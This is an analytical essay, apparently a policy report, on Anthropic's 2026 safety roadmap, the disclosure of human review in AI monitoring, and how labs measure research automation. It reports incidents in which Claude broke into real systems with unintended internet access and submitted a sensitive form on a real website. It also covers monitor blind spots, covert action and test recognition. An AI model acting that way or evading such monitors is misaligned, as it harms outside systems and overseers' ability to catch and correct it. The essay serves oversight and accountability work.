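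In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototypes of its main workflows, done real work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity, and listed the controls it needed. It had not focused on physical controls, "in favor of other work". Phase 1 did not require them, so Anthropic exceeded its promises for the phase in some respects, although it fell short of the full project in others. "Broadly achieved" seems fair, but phase 1 was meant to establish what extreme security would cost and how long it would take, and Anthropic's summary includes neither figure.

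The project seems to have changed some minds. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were practical, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. It also added the physical security of data centres to its list of broader improvements on the day it reported the missing physical controls, because it was building more of its own data centres. The work may simply have moved from one goal to another, though Anthropic doesn't connect the two changes.

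The second project dealt with tampering. A very capable attacker might alter a model after training to sabotage Anthropic's work or make the model serve the attacker. If the company could prove that an output came from a particular set of weights, such a change would be much harder to hide. Anthropic built a prototype that makes this check on models in real use. During the project, it also began signing all the text its models pass around inside the company. This has already caught one rare, harmless error.

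Anthropic slightly changed its goal from "provable inference" to "inference verification" in the same entry where it declared success. The company had decided that it needed high assurance, which it could get in several ways, and that strict proof was too narrow an aim. This is a sensible engineering judgement, but it also makes the goal easier to meet. Specialists can at least examine a research post on progress in provable inference, which Anthropic lists on its *Frontier Red Team* page.

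### Two goals that ended in documents

Many of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention" agreements to keep sensitive material private. If every customer had one, Anthropic would struggle to spot misuse that is visible only across many conversations. The February goal was to write an internal report on the problem by 1 April and, within six weeks of finishing it, either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't set one. Anthropic finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would not set a new goal.

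Anthropic therefore complied with the details of the goal, which allowed it to set no new goals. But the goal's summary had said that Anthropic would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the analysis, without mentioning that option. Anthropic explained that it had begun a major project to improve retention practices for certain future models, and that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions".

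That explanation is hard to reconcile with the reasons for having a roadmap. Anthropic publishes dates because it thinks they help departments coordinate, and changing what it retains from paying customers seems to require several departments to agree. The company may be right that this project already has enough momentum. But a public date also lets outsiders see whether the work is late, and they lost that check when Anthropic decided it didn't need a date for coordination. They also can't read the report, although Anthropic promised to publish an explanation of its new practices.

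Outsiders can read what Anthropic produced for its policymaker goal. The company was to publish, by 1 July, proposals for regulation that becomes stricter as the risks grow, from transparency rules for today's models to something closer to the oversight of nuclear power or banks. On 8 July it announced that its Advanced AI Framework met the goal. Neither the roadmap nor the archive gives the framework's publication date, so readers can't tell from them whether Anthropic met the deadline. A week's delay would hardly matter, but a record of deadlines should include the dates needed to check them.

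Whether the proposals are "ambitious", as the goal required, is a matter of opinion, but anyone can read them and judge. Anthropic itself identified a limitation within months, writing in October that the framework concentrates on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems and that governments may also need to address the speed of development. Its new goal on development speed allows it to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

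### What the archive makes visible

The archive of old wordings makes it harder for a company to edit a promise and then keep only the edited version, as the Constitution goal shows. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed the trigger to the deployment of a model trained on the updated text, and called this a clarification. Because training takes time, the 90 days now start later, perhaps by months. There is a good argument for the change, since a draft that no deployed model has been trained on affects nobody. But the new deadline is still looser, and readers can see this only because both versions are public.

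Old copies of the roadmap can also clear the company of suspicion. In July, Anthropic changed the target for one of the security projects from 15 September to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. Without an old copy, a reader could have taken this for another two-week slip. But after the May changes, the log entry on the same page had already given the date as 30 September, so anyone who had saved that version could confirm that the explanation was true.

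The archive doesn't record every change to the roadmap's goals. Anthropic adds a goal to the archive when it completes or "meaningfully" modifies it, and Anthropic decides which changes are meaningful. In October it added data centre security and platform security to its list of broader improvements, but the archive has no earlier version of that goal. The addition makes the goal more demanding, so there's no sign that Anthropic was hiding anything. Still, the company promised to complete a "strong majority" of the list, so adding items changes how many it must finish and which ones it can skip.

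### Self-grading and redaction

No entry in the 2026 record describes a goal as missed. Anthropic judged that it had met most of its goals, moved one date and retired one goal. Mowshowitz, reviewing the new policy in February, called flexibility its "fundamental design principle", and the October entries fit that design. Anthropic chose the test, ran it, interpreted the result and then decided whether to set a new goal.

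Anthropic was also more candid in these entries than it had to be. Outsiders could not have discovered that it had neglected the physical controls, cut back its red-teaming or stopped checking training data, so it could probably have marked all three "achieved" without being caught. This is some reason to trust the rest of the record, though the record could still contain mistakes that Anthropic hasn't noticed or judgements that are sincere but too generous.

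The jailbreak goal gives some support to the claim that public goals put useful pressure on a company, since Anthropic finished an uncertain research project early, though it may have done so anyway because it needed the tool. The mock research environment fell behind schedule as soon as it competed with other security work, and Anthropic concluded that a public date for data retention would add nothing. Neither of these cases shows a public commitment forcing the company to do something it would rather have put off.

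Redaction makes the security goals the hardest to check, even though it is easiest to justify there. If Anthropic announces next July that it has completed a strong majority of the improvements, people who can't see the full list won't know whether the unfinished items are trivial or vital. An auditor could read the list and publish a short statement on how many items were complete and whether they included the important ones. That would give the public a better basis for trust without helping an attacker.

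### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic also published a broader assessment of itself that year, its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, the company is legally obliged to balance its shareholders' interests against the public's. The report covers its work under five headings, which it calls pillars. The first two are that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that safe practice becomes universal and is backed by law. The others concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing the benefits of AI. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" its progress "on faith" and promises an honest accounting. Anthropic (2026) plans to repeat the assessment every year.

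The pillars are a much weaker standard for judging Anthropic than the roadmap. They describe a good future for the whole world but set no date for reaching it, and Anthropic accepts that it can succeed on some of them only with help from governments and other organisations. If safe practice hasn't become universal by 2030, nobody could say how much of that was Anthropic's fault. The roadmap's goals have specific dates, and Anthropic would be responsible for missing one.

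The benefit report, unlike the roadmap, follows about twelve pages of the company's own assessment with two pages of commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that also sees the unredacted roadmap. When it appointed the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke to the trust in July, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees are independent of its managers and investors and own no shares in the company. The trustees are much better placed than the public to judge whether "broadly achieved" was a fair description, or how much the unfinished red-teaming matters, but the roadmap's record contains no verdict from them on any goal. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It could give the trust a similar role in grading the roadmap.

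The trust could also act on a bad grade, at least in principle. It elects four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But the agreement that governs the trust is not public, and the trustees choose their own successors. One of the trust's four board seats was also vacant in October, so its directors had three of the six votes, and the chief executive breaks ties.

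## Reporting when a human reviews and what is automated

Two of the open goals on Anthropic's roadmap would have AI do more of the company's own checking. One is a system that investigates attacks largely by itself, and the other is AI that reads the records of the company's internal work. OpenAI already uses AI to check the work of other AI. As AI does more of this work, outsiders can learn less from the phrase "human oversight".

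Suppose AI agents carry out a million work sessions in a month. Staff could read every session, or only the ones that an automated monitor flags. A second AI system could sort the flagged sessions first and pass only the most serious few to staff. Staff could also read no sessions and look only at a monthly chart of the number of flags. A company could truthfully call any of these human oversight. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know the human-review trigger, which is the stated condition under which an automated process must hand a case to a person, and how many cases meet it.

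### Why people read less of the work

Companies automate code review mainly because of the volume of code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warned that AI agents working together soon write more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, an OpenAI researcher said that the company's code-review model now reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) in its internal repositories. Human review also became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

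OpenAI's 100 per cent is the share of changes that the model reviews. It does not show whether people also read all of those changes or almost none. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions of OpenAI's coding agent stop for human approval about 200 times less often when a separate AI agent does the reviewing.

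Oversight can improve even when humans review less. Someone who has to approve hundreds of routine actions a day will soon stop reading them carefully, while an AI monitor can read every record at any hour. The company is safer with the monitor if it catches more problems than the human reviewers did. A count of human reviews doesn't show whether it does, because that depends on how much the monitor misses.

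A monitor that worked well on earlier models may work less well on newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, calls an agent monitorable to the extent that a person or an automated system can catch it misbehaving. In pre-release testing, its researchers have tracked the properties that make models monitorable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

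### The two goals due in January 2027

Anthropic wants automated investigations because blocking individual answers doesn't stop an organised campaign. It has already seen sophisticated attempts to use its systems for espionage. Investigators have to look for patterns across many users and conversations, and Anthropic says in its roadmap that it can build a system that does this effectively "with minimal or no human involvement". The first version would cover only some of Anthropic's products and look only for possible cyber attacks.

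"Minimal" human involvement is very different from no human involvement. A person or an automated system has to decide whether the evidence amounts to an attack and what to do about the people behind it. In every case covered by Anthropic's threat report (2026), from December 2025 to August 2026, the company disrupted the activity and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. A mistaken investigation could therefore cut off an innocent customer or bring them to the attention of the police.

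It would be reasonable to fully automate the search for evidence and still have a person approve any referral to the authorities. The goal's wording allows this, but it also allows a system that makes referrals without anyone reviewing the case first. When Anthropic reports on this goal, it could usefully list the decisions that still need a person and say how often people overturned the system's conclusions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether "fully automated" describes a system that quickly gathers evidence for people to judge or one that judges cases without supervision.

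The "eyes on everything" goal covers Anthropic's own staff and models. The AI that reads the central records would look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Anthropic hopes to prevent theft and sabotage, ensure that Claude follows its Constitution, and detect tampering with training. The goal is only to move towards this kind of monitoring, but later on the same page Anthropic expects to have achieved it by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams.

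Central records would help human reviewers too, because they can't review work that wasn't recorded. It is harder to know whether to trust the AI that reads the records. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) describe AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and note that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. A monitor may then have the same blind spots as the agent it watches. They want independent evaluators inside a company to test, among other things, whether its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy. Having people read a random sample of records provides some protection, because their judgement doesn't depend on the model being sound.

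### What Anthropic says about monitoring its own models

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. Anthropic divides the measures into two groups. Asynchronous monitoring examines records after the event, mostly with automated tools. Blocking interventions can stop an action before it does damage. They include protections for the model weights, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), classifiers that block actions, and reviews of pull requests.

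If a person reviews a flag the next morning, the company can still reverse a bad code change, but it can't recall stolen weights. The report's main argument reflects this difference by treating reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately. For both, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated", at least where the misalignment behind it is known or appears only in particular contexts.

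An earlier Anthropic risk report had sections on automatic monitoring of Claude Code (the company's coding agent), checks on pull requests, and "informal monitoring" during ordinary use. Informal monitoring presumably means employees noticing odd model behavior. No set event triggers it, and it probably weakens as employees hand over longer tasks and watch less of the work. The August appendix has separate sections on how Anthropic tests its automated monitoring, monitoring during training and evaluations, and "important limitations".

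Anthropic also lists limits to its overall argument. For instance, its models might be better at acting covertly, or might recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either would affect the monitoring, because a monitor could look better than it is if it was tested on models that behave well when they suspect a test.

According to Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, part of the company's argument is that a misaligned model would have to think about its plan a great deal to succeed even once, so Anthropic would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz doubts this, partly because of what happened during some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had unintended access to the internet and broke into real systems, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after events at OpenAI. He is also glad that Anthropic publishes these reports, since it revealed a lot that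 it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the report's internal text. The outside reviewers could therefore judge whether the section's argument held together, but they could not count the flags in the company's logs.

### Records that nobody checked

Anthropic's follow-up to those break-ins includes figures that companies rarely publish about a large search. It first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and in July it reported three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)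 describes the wider search that followed. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The search was thorough, and Anthropic disclosed the earlier failure along with it, but both stages were automated. The first scan passed on about 1.9 per cent of the transcripts. If Claude had then passed on one in a thousand of those, people would have had more than 9,000 transcripts to read. Readers need to know how many transcripts people read in order to tell how much of the final conclusion rests on human judgement.

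The missing set also matters for measuring a monitor's errors. The search never examined those transcripts, so checking the monitor's decisions on the original 141,000, however carefully, would not reveal the January incident. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

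Anthropic disclosed a similar gap in its August report, this time in its defences against biological weapons. It pays outside workers to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that look for dangerous biological requests didn't run on any of this traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

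Afterwards Anthropic had an AI model scan the conversations it had kept. People then read 62 of those the model marked as high-risk, excluding those from Anthropic's own red-teamers, and found no case in which Claude had given an attacker usable help. That outcome is reassuring, but for eleven months the company had a monitor and presumably a rule for handling its flags, and neither had any effect on this traffic. If Anthropic had published a monthly count of flags from each part of its business, repeated zeros alongside millions of exchanges might have made someone suspicious much sooner.

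### The September measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes three measurements that the company thinks all frontier developers should publish, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Two of them, AI's share of research and the use of computing power, concern the pace of development. The third concerns "our ability to oversee and intervene" in what AI agents do on the company's systems.

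Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, sets out the company's reasons. People now give work to agents, which divide it into dozens of tasks for other agents. Without much notice, AI could go from collaborating with people to making the bigger decisions, such as which direction research should take. A person who approved the original request may know little about the decisions made by agents three levels down.

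Reports need separate figures for oversight and intervention. A monitor that reads an agent's log overnight oversees the agent but can't intervene in time, while a sandbox can stop an action that nobody reviews. Separating the actions that people check from those that AI checks would also help. AI could check all of an agent's work while people check almost none of it, and a single percentage for "oversight" would hide the difference.

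Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators inside the company verify such measurements. They would determine whether the figures are true, which outsiders can't do themselves. A single measurement can't show whether oversight is getting better or worse, so Anthropic would also need to repeat it with the same definitions, or explain any change to them.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

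A company could make its use of human review fairly clear on a single page. The table lists seven items for each monitoring system.

| Item | What the company would publish | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The kinds of event that must go to a person | Otherwise "human oversight" could mean almost anything |
| Threshold | How serious or how certain a case must be, at least in broad terms | A high threshold can make a broad trigger almost meaningless |
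| Cases escalated | The number of flags, beside the total number of sessions | The total shows how much the monitor covers, and a sudden fall in flags may mean it has broken |
| Share read by people | How many flagged cases a person read, and how staff chose them | AI may close most of the cases that it flags |
| Delay | The typical and the longest wait before a person reads a case | Late review can't prevent irreversible harm |
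| Estimated miss rate | How many problems the monitor probably overlooks, and how the company worked this out | A quiet monitor may be a blind one |
| Log of changes | The date of each change to the items above, with a reason | A company could otherwise relax a rule and report the result as an improvement |

Companies should measure the delay from the event itself. In the January case, Anthropic took about seven months to find the incident. If a company counted only from when a monitor raised a flag, a problem that no monitor noticed would have no recorded delay.

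These items describe what a company does. A company could go further and promise, for example, to have a person read every case above a certain severity within 24 hours, and to pause the agents involved if the queue grew too long to meet that deadline. Staff could then point to the rule if managers were tempted to let AI close the cases during a busy week. Without such a rule, people will probably read only what they have time for, which will be a shrinking share of cases if the number of agents keeps growing.

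### An invented example

A hypothetical company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions in a month. Its monitor flags 5,000 of them, and people read 500 of those. People also read 1,000 sessions drawn at random from the 995,000 that the monitor didn't flag, and find no problems in them.

A company could accurately describe the same work by saying that people review 10 per cent of flagged sessions, or that people read 0.05 per cent of all sessions because of a flag. The two figures leave very different impressions, which is a good reason to publish the counts themselves.

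The monitor may still miss some problems even though the sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions contained none. If a fraction *p* of the unflagged sessions contain a problem, the chance of drawing 1,000 without one is (1 − *p*) to the power of 1,000, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.3 per cent. Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, which says that when a random sample of *n* cases contains no problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that limit is 0.3 per cent, so the monitor could have missed a problem in up to about 2,985 of the 995,000 unflagged sessions.

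The true number may well be zero, but the sample can't reasonably rule out any number up to 2,985. Suppose the company chose its 500 flagged sessions at random and reviewers found a real problem in 50. That suggests about 500 real problems among all 5,000 flagged sessions. The monitor could then have caught every problem, or only about one in seven if it missed 2,985. An outsider who knew only that the random sample was clean wouldn't know how wide that range is.

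A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to read. To bring the upper limit down to about 100 sessions, people would have to read about 30,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year for one full-time reader. Random reading is almost useless for finding very rare and very serious events, because any sample small enough for people to read will almost certainly contain none.

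Planted tests can help with rare events. The company stages sessions with known problems, mixes them with real ones, and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags all 200 planted sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5 per cent on its miss rate for problems of that kind. That limit may not hold for real misbehaviour, which may look quite different from anything the testers thought of. A company should therefore publish both results and describe what it planted. Neither method would have found the January incident, because both assume that the monitor sees all the traffic.

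The example also shows how a company could improve one figure without improving its oversight. If it raised the monitor's threshold so that 1,000 sessions were flagged for review instead of 5,000, and people still read 500, the share of flagged sessions that people read would rise from 10 to 50 per cent. An outsider could spot this from the number of flags and the log of changes, but not from the percentage.

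### Would publishing this help attackers?

One objection to publishing what triggers human review is that attackers could infer what doesn't. Anthropic gives a similar reason for redacting its roadmap, and the concern is serious, because exact detection rules could help a spy or a criminal far more than they would help the public. AI models may also learn about a company's monitoring from published text that ends up in their training data.

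However, a company can report most of the items in the table without disclosing those rules. It can say that a person reviews suspected theft of model weights without describing the signs it looks for. It can publish the number of flags, the share that people read and an estimated miss rate without saying which sessions it flagged or missed. An attacker learns from this that the monitor is imperfect, which any competent attacker already assumes.

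Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a number of incidents into four categories, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The company left out the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the public could still learn what kinds of thing had gone wrong and how serious Anthropic thought they were. Because some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

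Some of these items are more sensitive than others. If a company published its precise review delay, an attacker would know how long they had before anyone looked, so the company might instead publish a range or confirm only that it met its own limit. A company should fix a gap in coverage before disclosing it, as Anthropic did with the contractor traffic. It could share detailed thresholds with people who have a reason to see them and a duty to keep them secret. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, likewise suggests that companies share its most sensitive metrics only with governments or outside auditors.

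As with the redacted security goals, an auditor who had seen the full rules could then publish a short statement confirming that the triggers match the public description, that the company counted its cases correctly, and that no change during the period quietly reduced what people read. Security is a weak reason to withhold the figures that can be public, and a company that withholds even the number of cases its staff read is mostly protecting itself from awkward questions.

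## Reporting how much AI research is done by AI

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones by writing code, running experiments and analysing results, but outsiders can't see how much of the work the models do. As Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), benchmarks show a lot about what a model can do but not how far it speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published some such evidence between September and November 2026.

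### Why outsiders want the figure

One worry is that AI will speed up work on new capabilities more than work on safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the March 2026 proposal, suggests that safety work may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. An AI agent can quickly find out whether its change made a training run cheaper, but it can't easily tell whether a change made a model safer, because a model that seems to behave well may be hiding its misbehaviour. Suppose AI lets capability teams do three months' work in one month and lets safety teams do two months' work in the same time. After a year, the capability teams will have done 36 months of work and the safety teams 24.

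Automating research may also leave fewer people who understand it. A company with capable agents may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code they need to spot mistakes. In the extreme case, a handful of people could decide whether to build and release dangerous models, with few colleagues in a position to object. The proposal uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

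Automation could also narrow that gap. Agents leave fuller logs than people do, and a company can monitor them all day without invading anyone's privacy. Researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on checking, but they could also spend it on building more capable models. Outsiders therefore need to know both how much of the research AI does and what happens to safety work and oversight as that share rises.

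### Anthropic's 26 per cent

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" about 26 per cent of this work in August.

Anthropic rated AI's role in its research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, likens the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. Work counts as "led" by AI at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. At AL3, people and AI collaborate. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

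Anthropic built the index in four steps.

1. It sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and drew from them about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

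The index starts from work the company actually did, which is a big advantage over a benchmark. But some work, such as a conversation about which line of research to drop, leaves little written record. People probably still do most of this work, so a sample of documents may make the company look more automated than it is.

The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26 per cent would be about 98 of them, and a minor chore would count as much as designing a new model. Weighting the categories by staff hours or by importance would each give a different result.

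In February the figure was below 1 per cent. The increase may reflect a dramatic change in how Anthropic works, but any measure with a threshold can exaggerate a gradual change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have meant that a quarter of the work reached AL4 by August. The share of work at every level in both months would help readers tell which happened.

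Another concern is that Claude both researched and graded the tasks, so a mistaken idea of what Claude contributes could affect both steps. Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean summary, that outside verification would require a common method and a check on Claude's grading by a third party or another company's model. An easier first step would be to have the researchers who did the work grade a few hundred random tasks themselves, and to publish how often they agreed with Claude.

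### Where Anthropic's computing power went

Anthropic also estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to the company's overall effort. The estimate also covers only one week, and a single large training run could halve the percentage even if the amount of safety work stayed the same.

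Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. EconoTimes reports it as the share of research computing power used by AI-led research, while Park reports it as safety's share of the computing power within AI-led research. If Park is right, safety's share of the AI-led work was twice its share of all the work, which would be mild evidence that safety research at Anthropic isn't lagging behind other research in automation. The figure EconoTimes describes has no bearing on safety. Park's version fits the rest of the measure better, since the measure is about safety's share, but the figure is too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

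To check the split, outsiders would need the category definitions, and someone would have to rerun the classification on a random sample. The definitions matter because some work could fit more than one category. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety or as product development.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI reports its progress against targets it set in advance. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an AI assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first and was making strong progress towards the second.

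OpenAI defines a "research intern" as an AI system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that completed one in ten such tasks would arguably qualify. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

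Much of OpenAI's evidence was about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek rightly reads this as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace, since an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full day to the total.

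Spending on AI also doesn't show how much AI helps researchers, although they presumably wouldn't use so much if it didn't help. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers, and by its November report the figure was $2,400. Epoch AI also found in *Data Insights* that this spending had recently doubled about every month.

OpenAI also reported success rates, using an "agentic classifier" (an AI agent) to judge outcomes. These rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. The company reasonably excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, but open-ended research is probably overrepresented among those tasks, and the agents may be worse at it.

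### The 46 per cent in November

OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives a more informative number. When researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported for TechRadar that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code (the software that runs a finished model).

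In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated intern capable of some tasks lasting days. A month later, its agents were failing to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. These results are compatible with the announcement, because the definition of an intern allows for human direction, but anyone who took "intern" to mean a reliable junior colleague would have been misled.

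Part of the rise from 23 to 46 per cent could also come from a change in the kinds of task researchers delegate. Suppose they delegated only monitoring and inference code, with success rates fixed at 79 and 25 per cent. If monitoring grew from 30 to 70 per cent of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 41 to 63 per cent without the agents improving at either. OpenAI's September report did find notable growth in the use of agents to monitor runs. A change in tasks could also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems. Success rates by type of task for both months would separate these effects from real improvement.

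### Why the headline figures can't be compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 26 per cent | 46 per cent |
| What it counts | Work in which AI takes the lead | Tasks that agents finish without help |
| Out of what | AI research and development across the company | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents |
| Judge | A Claude model | OpenAI, which used an AI classifier for its September success rates |
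| Period | August 2026, with tasks drawn from July records | October 2026 |

The two percentages don't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research, if only because their denominators differ. Suppose researchers at one company give agents 10 per cent of their tasks, and the agents finish 90 per cent of those. At a second company, researchers give agents all their tasks, and the agents finish 40 per cent. The first company would report the higher success rate, but its agents would complete only 9 per cent of all tasks, compared with 40 per cent at the second.

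The two companies' reports could be made comparable, however, because both companies already use tools from Epoch AI. Anthropic uses Epoch's automation scale, and OpenAI uses Epoch's list of AI research phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If both companies gave an automation level for each phase, readers could compare them and see whether AI was moving from writing code into choosing what to study. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced.

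Neither percentage measures the speed of progress. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 per cent one step at a time, as before, a project would take 74 per cent as long and the company would move about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because experiments have to wait for computing power. OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind its usage figures, as the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

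Experts disagree widely about how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up the overall pace of AI development. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, estimating that the pace would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's reasoning seemed to require them to work about forty times as fast. By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP's (2026) summary. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

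### What the companies still don't report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen metrics and recommends using them together, since each has weaknesses that others can offset. Companies already publish some of these metrics, at least in part.

| Proposed metric | What Anthropic and OpenAI have published |
|---|---|
| AI's performance on tests of research skill | Benchmark results, often in system cards |
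| Staff views on AI's usefulness | A section of OpenAI's November report |
| How researchers spend their time | A section of OpenAI's November report |
| Distribution of computing power | One week from Anthropic, and some of OpenAI's training over the summer |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | A related comparison of agent use with labour costs, from OpenAI |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Accounts of particular incidents, rather than a regular count |
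| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI's statement that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Not among either company's headline measures |
| What AI may do without human approval | Not among either company's headline measures |

The companies have published more about how much AI they use than about its effects. Anthropic's measure of agent oversight is a partial exception, since it revealed that only about 50 transcripts a week go to a human reviewer. The imbalance is sometimes justified, because the proposal rates information about high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive on the grounds that it could expose a company's strategy.

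That reason doesn't apply to the most important omission, the relative speed of safety and capability work. Neither the 26 per cent nor the 46 per cent figure separates safety research from other research. The proposal recommends that companies track this relative speed, and two of its suggested methods are fairly easy. A company could compare how fast models improve on safety and capability research tasks, or it could survey its staff and compare answers from teams such as safety and pretraining. The proposal rates such surveys as highly feasible and not very sensitive.

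People are bad at judging how much faster AI makes them, so individual survey answers are unreliable. But if everyone at a company overestimates by a similar amount, surveys could still be useful for comparing teams. Suppose capability researchers report working three times as fast and safety researchers twice as fast. Both numbers may be inflated, but the difference would be worth investigating, especially if it grew from one survey to the next. Anthropic's 6 per cent can't substitute for this comparison, because a share of computing power measures what a team received during a week, not how much more the team can now achieve with it.

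### A roadmap to automation and a roadmap for safety

OpenAI's targets for September 2026 and March 2028 amount to a short roadmap to automation. Like Anthropic's safety roadmap, they give dates that outsiders can remember and journalists can check. They also put similar pressure on the company's staff, but toward automating research rather than meeting safety goals. If OpenAI misses its March 2028 target, the public may wait longer for the benefits but will have more time to prepare for the dangers, whereas a missed safety goal leaves the public less protected than it was told to expect.

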